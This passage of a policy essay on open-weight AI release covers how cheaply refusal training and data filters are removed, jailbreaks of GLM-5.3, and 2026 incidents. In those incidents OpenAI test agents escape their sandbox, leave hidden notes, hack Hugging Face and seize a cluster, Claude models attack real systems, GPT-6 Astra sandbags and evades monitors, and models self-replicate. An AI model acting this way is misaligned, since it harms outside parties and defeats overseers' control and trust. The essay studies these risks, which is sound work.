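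A release in the middle of a takeoff would help the recipient more. Suppose the leader has completed ten doublings and then publishes everything it has learned. With 1/*k* of the leader's computing power, the recipient can now improve the software as fast as the leader did at the start if

*k* ≤ 2^(10(1 − 1/*r*)).

If experiments also need computing power, with Kwa's weight of 0.55 on research labour, the 1 inside the inner brackets becomes 0.55.

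| Recipient's share of the leader's computing power | *r* needed if research needs only researchers | *r* needed if it also needs experiments |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| One tenth | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| One hundredth | 3.0 | no value is enough |
| One thousandth | about 290 | no value is enough |

If *r* is 1.2, the central published estimate, only organisations with at least about a third of the leader's computing power could use a release of this kind to continue at that pace. If *r* is 3, near the top of the published range, a hundredth would be enough, but only if experiments were not a constraint. The calculation overstates what recipients could do, because the weights alone would not give them everything the leader had learned.

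How far AI researchers can make up for missing chips is disputed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing power a weight of about two-thirds, in which case *r* would have to exceed 3 before anyone's progress accelerated by itself. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula under which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If that formula is right, a group with a thousandth of the leader's computing power could never exceed about 3 per cent of the leader's present pace. But *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that better researchers might need fewer experiments because they would design and choose them better, which would weaken the limit, perhaps by a lot.

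On most of these assumptions, only a few companies and governments would have enough computing power for a takeoff, but groups with far less could use the results if someone published them. After ten doublings, one eight-chip server could do what about 8,000 chips did before. A group with no hope of continuing the takeoff could then rent the equivalent of what was recently a large company's data centre for $38 an hour.

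## Can safeguards survive once anyone can change the weights?

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can decide which of its safeguards to keep, and most of the protection around a leading model is outside the weights. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it said it had added systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Of these three safeguards, only the refusal training is in the weights. According to Axios, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls.

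| Safeguard | Where it operates | After an open release |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and bans | The developer's servers | Neither reaches private copies |
| Classifiers, which screen requests and answers | Usually the developer's servers | Users can run a published classifier or leave it out |
| Refusal training | The weights | Comes with every copy, but further training removes it cheaply |
| Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model | The weights | Comes with every copy, but further training usually brings the knowledge back quickly |
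| Filtered training data, so that the model never learns the material | The weights | Lasts longest, because the user has to supply what is missing |

A developer could keep some control by publishing only part of a model and running the rest itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, and that nobody knows how much harder reconstruction becomes with large models. Developers could also encrypt a model so that only they can prepare inputs for it, but so far this works only for models with tens of millions of weights, which are tens of thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3.

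### How well refusals hold

Recent open-weight models refuse fairly little even before anyone alters them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

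The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or in dual-use biology, which can serve both good and harmful ends. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* adds that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI's result is starker than CAISI's, probably because an openly criminal request is easier to recognise as harmful than a technical job that a legitimate security tester might also set.

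Tests of other models gave similar results. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past these refusals with little effort. Irregular saw no refusals from GLM-5.3 in its 13 attack scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

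These results are mostly evidence that the developers trained weak refusals or chose to allow security work. They are weaker evidence of how long strong refusals would last, because CAISI and Irregular tested the models as released. Anthropic did alter GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, and that none succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

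The 100 per cent figure is for a copy that Anthropic had modified to weaken its refusals, as ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* explains. The modification cost about $4,400 in computing. Afterwards the model refused only 2 to 12 per cent of requests on three standard tests. It did as well as before on scientific tests, and its scores fell by only a few per cent on some hacking tests.

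Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its finding agrees with AISI's view that people who have the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models from which users have deliberately removed the guardrails.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

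Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard built into the weights survives further training by someone else. Researchers measure it by how much training an attacker needs to bring back the unwanted behaviour, counted in steps (small updates to the weights), tokens, computing time or money. Casper and colleagues think that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make removing one take a lot of training.

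A model's refusals are easy to remove because the knowledge needed to answer is still in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research finding that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model to change its internal activity on harmful examples while keeping it the same on harmless text. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model not to behave that way.

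Researchers who invent such defences often report that they withstand thousands of training examples or more. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defences erode under continued training.

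Developers may also overestimate their safeguards because they often test only the unmodified model. *TamperBench* (2026) points out this problem and provides a standard set of attacks to correct it. It also notes that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, so a company that adapts a model to its own work might unintentionally remove some of the protection.

### Filtering biology out of the training data

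The most durable method so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. A program checked every document against a list of suspicious terms and immediately cleared more than 90 per cent of the documents. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents meant for the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. This review used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as the training.

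The researchers then tested the models with harmless multiple-choice questions on topics close to bioweapons. They had trained the unfiltered model until it got about half of these right, compared with a quarter for guessing. The filtered models did much worse on these questions but no worse on tests of general ability. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps (300 million tokens) of further training on text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with the other defences could withstand.

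That is still only about one part in 1,800 of the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filter would cost less than $100.

Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. The team trained models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at those proteins and hardly affected their performance on others, and this effect grew with model size. But most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the largest model predicted the effects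 of mutations almost as well with filtering as without.

The team then trained the filtered models on the missing sequences until they handled viral proteins as well as the unfiltered ones.

| Model size | Calculations needed to undo the filter | Cost | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million weights | 0.29–0.44 × 10^18 | about $1 | 0.10–0.16% |
| 650 million weights | 4.1–4.6 × 10^18 | about $15 | 0.33–0.37% |
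| 3 billion weights | 14–24 × 10^18 | $47–79 | 0.25–0.42% |

The last column assumes that the original training took six calculations per token for each weight. The costs of the two smaller models assume the same price per calculation as the largest. The models lost a little ability on other proteins, but far less than they regained on viral ones.

The dollar amounts are small mainly because the models are small. If the share of training needed to undo the filter stayed between the 0.055 per cent in *Deep Ignorance* and the 0.42 per cent in the table, undoing it on a model that cost $300 million to train would cost roughly $0.2 million to $1.3 million. That would deter many criminals but not a government. However, this estimate extrapolates far beyond the models tested, and studies disagree about whether the share rises with model size. The cost could also be lower if an attacker needed to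 restore only one narrow piece of knowledge.

All these estimates assume that the attacker has the missing data and knows how to train a model. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers would lack the data or the skill. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much of an obstacle getting the data would be.

Filtering also removes useful material. Casper and colleagues note that the *Deep Ignorance* filter discarded many harmless documents, and a model that knows little about viruses is less useful to people developing vaccines. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), try to lose less harmless material by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents.

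*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that steers unwanted knowledge into particular weights during training, so that the developer can then delete those weights. For the same amount of biology removed, a model trained on Wikipedia kept more of its other knowledge with this method than with data filtering. As models grew, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the remaining weights. A developer could offer the complete model to trusted users and publish the reduced one.

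### Why this works less well for hacking

Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science. Casper and colleagues report that it has a less durable effect on general tendencies such as toxicity, or on niche scientific topics. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to beneficial ones, as offensive hacking is to defensive security.

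Hacking ability is difficult to filter out because it draws on the same skills as programming. To repair a security flaw, a model has to recognise it and understand how an intruder could use it. The knowledge this requires, such as how programs use memory and how computers communicate, appears throughout ordinary technical writing. A filter strict enough to remove it would probably ruin the model's ability to program, which many customers pay for. Anthropic describes the same difficulty with the safeguards on its closed models, since it wants defenders to be able to scan their own code for weaknesses.

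Models also learn hacking by practice. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it attempt security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios. A developer can leave out this practice, but general programming skill will still carry over to hacking. That is probably why leaving hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training lowered its score by only about ten points on Moonshot's own test.

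### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can try to find out how dangerous other people could make the model by changing them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It postponed the release for extra testing, trained gpt-oss to carry out malicious tasks, and compared the result with existing models. Özcan and colleagues write that OpenAI concluded gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than models people already had.

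Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI acknowledged that the release could add new biological capabilities.

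Testing a model after trying to make it dangerous gives much better evidence of the risk than testing the unmodified model, because refusals can't hide what the model can do. If a skilled team with plenty of computing power tries hard and fails, most downloaders would probably fail too.

But the test cannot rule out that someone will later find a better training method, as Z.ai did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, or give the model better tools. Comparing a model with existing ones also measures only the risk it adds, so a model could pass even if it and its competitors could all cause serious harm.

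Özcan and colleagues also object that OpenAI made its judgment without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. When Casper and colleagues wrote their survey, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such a test before release.

### Closed models get jailbroken too

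The safeguards on closed models often fail as well. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *TamperBench* notes that customers who are allowed to fine-tune a closed model can disguise harmful training data to get it past the developer's screening. A closed model with poor safeguards could therefore be easier to misuse than an open-weight model with carefully filtered training data.

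A closed developer, by contrast, can respond to problems found after release. Anthropic invites security researchers to report ways around the hacking safeguards on Fable 5 and can review what they find. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the old one. It could not have done the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight gpt-oss models. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading the larger of these models more than three million times a month.

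An attacker who jailbreaks a closed model risks detection with every request, and the jailbreak works only until the developer blocks it. Once someone has removed the refusals from an open-weight model, they can share the altered copy with people who couldn't have made it themselves.

### What fast progress does to safeguards

A more capable model may be able to look up information that its developer filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool would. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information. Human experts search better than novices because they know what to look for, so filtering may still hinder a model that can search. Casper and colleagues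 know of no direct test of this in large models.

A model might also infer the knowledge filtered out of its training data from harmless facts. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models can infer general knowledge from information scattered across their training data, but say they don't know whether larger models will need stricter filters. So far, filtering has impaired larger models more than smaller ones. Maiwald and colleagues found this with proteins, and Rathi and Radford found it with small language models. But these models did little reasoning, and a model with superhuman research ability could presumably rediscover much of what human biologists discovered.

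Even a filter that keeps working gives society less time to prepare when progress is fast. As the protein models grew, those trained without viral proteins improved only 36 per cent as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations. If filtering slowed the growth of some dangerous ability to 36 per cent of its usual pace, and unfiltered models would reach a harmful level in 12 months, filtered models would take 33 months, giving society 21 extra months. If all progress were 5.5 times as fast, the same filter would give less than four extra months.

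Faster progress would also make safeguards cheaper to remove. If ten doublings of software efficiency applied equally to fine-tuning, the $1.3 million estimate above would fall to about $1,300. Attackers would need less skill too, because AI agents can already do some post-training.

AI could also speed up research on safeguards. Tamper resistance suits automated research fairly well because a program can measure how much training a defence withstands. But people who design defences have repeatedly overrated them, and AI systems that optimise defences against one set of attacks could make the same mistake faster. The research also has a large gap in scale to close, since *Deep Ignorance* used models with 6.9 billion weights and Kimi K3, released less than a year later, has about 400 times as many.

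Every developer near the frontier would also have to adopt the safeguards. If one company filters its training data carefully and another publishes an equally capable model trained on unfiltered data, people who want the dangerous ability will download the second. Filtering has to happen before the main training run, so developers can't add it at the last minute. Casper and colleagues warn that developers may discover a faulty filter only after a long run ends, and might then have to train the model again. Since large runs take months, a takeoff that lasts less than a year would leave time for only a few attempts.

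## How controllable are the most capable systems, and what does open release change?

Developers don't fully control their strongest models, even on their own computers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could shut the agents down once it understood what was happening. Nobody could shut down every copy of a published model, so the effect of an open release depends heavily on how much of a developer's control comes from measures outside the weights.

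### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to turn a flaw in a program into a working attack and obtain a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents worked in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. They had no internet access but could install software from a package server inside OpenAI. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the company trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

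During training in May, agents started leaving notes for one another on the package server. They also found a way to reach the internet through it. The table gives the main events. Most of the dates are from OpenAI, and the alert on 27 June is from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
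| 12–26 May | Left the first note and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the package server | An alert reached on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the server, then set up a new message board after the repair | OpenAI rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the old board, and resumed testing |
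| 10–13 July | Found exposed passwords, broke into Hugging Face and took private data | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July |
| 13–19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own network and took over a research cluster | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests |

METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 5 per cent of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and nearly all the rest came from the internal model. Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face server, they gained administrator access to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

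Using an AI system that sorts security alerts, Hugging Face found the intruders. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the route they had used, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to the police. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets. At that point, it did not know whose agents the intruders were.

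Neither did OpenAI. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. The Decoder points out that by then at least a week had passed since the agents first misbehaved.

Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. The agents kept working inside OpenAI for several more days, until the company ended the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the internal model and closely related models. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version it had missed.

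### Was it only bad containment?

On a sceptical reading, the incident shows careless testing and bad habits from training, and gives no reason to think the models had aims of their own. A later Hugging Face timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), supports this reading by describing the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test.

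OpenAI's evidence mostly supports this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had rewarded earlier, smaller forms of cheating. Most of the agents had obtained the correct flag by a shortcut days before, but they continued because they had read that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

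OpenAI had also turned off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. When it later recreated the test conditions with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI was also not running its monitoring system on these tests. That system reads a model's chain of thought, the text the model writes while working through a problem. OpenAI calculates that the current version of the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

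The sceptical reading is probably right about the agents' aims. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although many tried to hide evidence of cheating from the scorer. But a system can do damage without having aims of its own. Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and did it anyway. One stopped over this concern, then resumed when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Others refused to take part, which suggests that the training had worked in some copies of the same model and failed in others.

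Anthropic at first gave a similar explanation for its own incidents, but later withdrew part of it. In four cases, Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In July, Anthropic called the three cases it then knew of closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

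The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. When Anthropic replayed the episode with stronger hints that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when given unambiguous proof that the environment was real. An internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real, but in most replays it kept attacking.

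None of the four incidents involved coordination between agents, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. Isolation would have prevented the harm, as Anthropic itself believes. But the incidents suggest that good isolation may not be enough, because a model that will ignore signs of real damage needs isolation that never fails.

### Are newer models easier to control?

Newer models behave better in tests, but they may be harder to monitor. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the later Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The later models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true, so the 30 per cent figure might overstate the danger. Anthropic's usual pre-release tests had given no warning of the incidents.

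OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports a similar improvement. The company replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while sabotaging a task. OpenAI has mostly seen this when the model was told to do it, so it shows an ability that the model might never use on its own.

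Anthropic's experience is another reason not to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring alone. One of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. Other safeguards, including the filters on Anthropic's public models, would have blocked the attack.

Anthropic and OpenAI have become more cautious. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August and had no plan to release a stronger internal model. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run after July. The Insider's *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость* reports that OpenAI paused training new models in late September, after more incidents with its agents.

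### Could a model keep itself running?

The most serious kind of loss of control requires a system that people cannot switch off. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it hard to remove. It expected this to change substantially within months. The July incident came four months after the period studied, and OpenAI was still able to remove the agents within days of noticing them.

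A system could also survive by copying itself to other people's computers. The research group Palisade tested this in May 2026 on machines it had deliberately made easy to break into. Euronews (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, spread to computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt. Each copy broke into the next machine, moved its weights there and started another copy. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts, and a larger Qwen model in 19 per cent.

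Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts, but it was copying Qwen's weights rather than its own. The Decoder explains that closed models can't reach their own weights through the services that outsiders use. An open-weight model can, because it runs from files on the same machine. The difference between open and closed models is smaller inside a developer's own network, where OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster.

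If each copy makes *n* attempts before somebody shuts it down, and each succeeds with probability *p*, it produces *np* new copies on average. The number of copies grows if *np* is greater than 1. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate, a little over three attempts would be enough. On ordinary, better-protected computers, *p* would be much lower. The model also needs a machine with a powerful graphics processor, and it would run out of easy targets as owners repaired them.

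Model size also affects how easily a model can spread. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one high-end chip, whereas Kimi K3 needs a server with eight of the newest chips, and few poorly secured computers have that hardware. The models that can spread most easily are therefore still fairly weak. If a takeoff made small models as capable as today's large ones, this protection would disappear.

Palisade instructed the models to copy themselves, so its experiment doesn't show whether a model would do so unprompted. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known attacks. With open weights, the two concerns overlap, because a criminal could give a model the same instruction Palisade did.

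### Can safety research keep up with a takeoff?

If AI speeds up its own development, it might also speed up safety work. Developers already use it for some of that work. When Anthropic looked for further incidents, a first scan picked out 9.2 million of roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude then reviewed those and found no other case as severe as the four already known. After the July break-in, OpenAI used its own models to search its infrastructure for security flaws. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028 that can advance alignment as well as deep learning.

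Searches like these work best when people can already describe what they are looking for. The 2026 incidents were harder to describe in advance. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added such a test, but thinks its testing probably still has other gaps.

Explaining a failure can also be harder than reducing it. Anthropic found that more alignment training made its models less prone to biased reasoning, but it could not find a single root cause for the bias. It also expects some of the work, including monitoring models and training them not to cheat, to get harder as models advance.

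As with code review, whatever people still have to do themselves limits the pace of the whole. If a share *j* of safety research depends on human judgment that can't go faster, and AI makes the rest *k* times as fast, the overall speedup is

1 / (*j* + (1 − *j*)/*k*).

Suppose a takeoff fits five years of capability progress into six months, so *k* is 10, and human judgment makes up a fifth of safety research. Safety research then goes about 3.6 times as fast, which amounts to less than two years of work in those six months. Capability research needs judgment too, but it is easier to tell whether a new training method made a model better at programming than whether it made the model trustworthy.

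Safety research could still keep up if developers slowed down, or if models learned to anticipate new failures as well as experts do. On present evidence, a developer in a fast takeoff would probably be better protected against failures it could already measure than against new ones, so it would depend heavily on monitoring, isolation and the ability to stop.

### What changes when others hold the weights

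A developer that releases weights openly gives up those three protections for every copy it doesn't run. The July incident shows how much they can matter. The instructions and software that reduced attacks more than 100-fold are not part of the weights. A careful downloader could build something similar, but the developer can't require it, and someone who wants an aggressive hacking agent would leave it out.

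Recall was difficult even inside OpenAI, which overlooked one version of the model for about six days after locking down the others. With a published model, the developer would have to find copies on computers it doesn't own, in countries where it may have no legal power. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement. It would require large developers to be able to suspend or shut down their most powerful models. A developer of open weights could do this for its own service, but not for copies run by others.

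Developers can also discover a flaw after release. Anthropic could move its customers from Mythos 5 to a version that took harmful actions less often. If it had published the weights of Mythos 5, people could still run the original, and some might prefer it because it gives up less easily.

The risk of losing control also rises with the number of operators. Suppose 1,000 organisations run a dangerous model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing control of it. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for a single operator. Real operators differ, and the least careful would probably cause most of the risk. But a leading laboratory has stronger models and far more computing power than most downloaders, so its accidents could be much larger.

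Some people would deliberately remove a model's restraints and let it run, and a developer could not prevent that by being more careful.

### The missing plan for open models

Dickson criticizes takeoff forecasts for ignoring what happens once anyone can download a frightening model, and the gap extends beyond forecasts. Developers and governments have plans to monitor, isolate, shut down and retrain a closed model that misbehaves. No comparable plan exists for an open-weight model, because each of these steps needs the cooperation of whoever runs the copy. If a published model could spread and resist removal, nobody could recall it after an accident or a deliberate act set it loose.

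The argument requires that alignment training be imperfect or removable, that at least one operator be careless or malicious, and that the model be able to survive attempts to stop it. It does not require every copy to be dangerous. There is good evidence for the first two conditions, but the third is the least supported today, since METR did not think that internal agents could maintain a robust rogue deployment in early 2026, and open-weight models are some months behind those agents.

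Hugging Face's response also shows that defenders can act without controlling the weights. It expelled the agents before it knew which model they used, and analysed their actions with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. Companies that rent out chips could cut off a runaway system, and internet providers could help isolate it. These measures might amount to a plan if somebody organised them in advance. They would work best against large models, which need expensive servers, and worst against small ones that fit on a single chip.

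### If closed developers lose control first

The main objection is that open release comes too late to matter. Closed developers have the most capable systems, so if nobody knows how to align them, a leading laboratory will lose control of one, with disastrous results, before open-weight models reach the same level. The July incident is consistent with this argument, since it began with an unreleased model at a closed developer.

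The reply is that the leading laboratories might learn to align their systems, or contain them for long enough, and unaligned open copies of similar ability would then appear some months later. The aligned systems would have to defend successfully against copies whose operators had removed every restraint, for as long as those copies existed.

Let *q* be the chance that closed developers irreversibly lose control first, and *u* the chance that an open copy causes a comparable disaster if they don't. If the release doesn't affect *q*, it adds a risk of

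(1 − *q*) × *u*.

If *u* is 20 per cent, for example, the release adds 2 percentage points when *q* is 90 per cent and 16 points when *q* is 20 per cent. The objection is therefore strong only for someone nearly certain that closed developers will fail.

| Situation when open-weight models reach a dangerous level | What an open release adds |
|---|---|
| Closed developers have already lost control for good | Almost nothing |
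| Closed developers contain models that they can't align | Possibly a great deal, because the containment doesn't come with the weights |
| Aligned systems are much stronger and defenders use them widely | Probably limited damage |
| Aligned systems exist, but few defenders have them or attack is much easier than defence | Possibly a great deal |

The objection tends to leave out the case in which developers can't align their models but can contain them, which is the closest to how things stood in late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic run models with known flaws behind monitors and filters, and have so far recovered from the failures. If that continued as the models grew stronger, publishing one's weights would remove most of what had kept it safe.

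A faster takeoff can both lower and raise the risk that open release adds. It leaves less time for alignment research, which makes a closed developer more likely to lose control first, so open release adds less risk. If open models still trail closed ones by the same amount of time, aligned systems also have a larger capability lead over any open copy. But defenders have less time to put those systems to use, and a developer that published its newest model during the takeoff would remove the lead.

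## Do defenders get enough time before dangerous capabilities are public?

Defenders get some warning, because closed models show what anyone will be able to download a few months later. In hacking, those months have been enough for well-staffed companies to fix many flaws, but not for the volunteers and slow-moving organisations that much of the internet depends on. In biology, some of the most important defences take years to put in place. If AI progress speeds up, the lag between closed and open models might stay the same, but much less time would pass between the first small harms and very large ones.

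### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) for the period before a dangerous AI ability becomes widely available. During this buffer, people already know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. Toner thinks it would be a mistake to try to keep such an ability out of circulation forever. The cost of reproducing any fixed level of ability falls quickly, so a government would have to watch more and more people and computers to enforce a ban. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

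Toner's proposal concerns misuse. She is much less hopeful that society could adapt in the same way to systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

For a buffer to be long enough, defenders have to finish their work before it ends:

time to find the weakness + time to fix it + time to deploy the fix < preparation time.

If defenders first see an ability when a closed model is released, their preparation time is the lag before an open model matches it. For GLM-5.3's hacking ability, CAISI estimated a lag of about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, while Epoch AI estimated six to seven. A developer can lengthen the preparation time by giving defenders a model before releasing it to everyone else. The time has to be enough for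 even the slowest organisation whose failure would be a disaster, because attackers can choose their targets.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic tried to give defenders extra time when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave the model only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by late May. Several partners were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before.

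Some of them also fixed the flaws quickly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, up from an average of about 100 a month the year before.

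Progress was much slower in open-source software, which companies everywhere use but volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than a thousand such projects. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports how far the work had got by 2 November, almost seven months after the programme began.

| Stage | Number | Share of all findings |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the model found | 37,966 | 100% |
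| Findings that outside security firms checked | 6,376 | 17% |
| Findings that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
| Findings for which maintainers published a fix | 629 | 1.7% |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. At the average pace so far, fixing the rest would take about four more years. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. It counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. Cornelißen explains that this count leaves out fixes that maintainers published without replying to Anthropic, and that VulnCheck sells data about security flaws.

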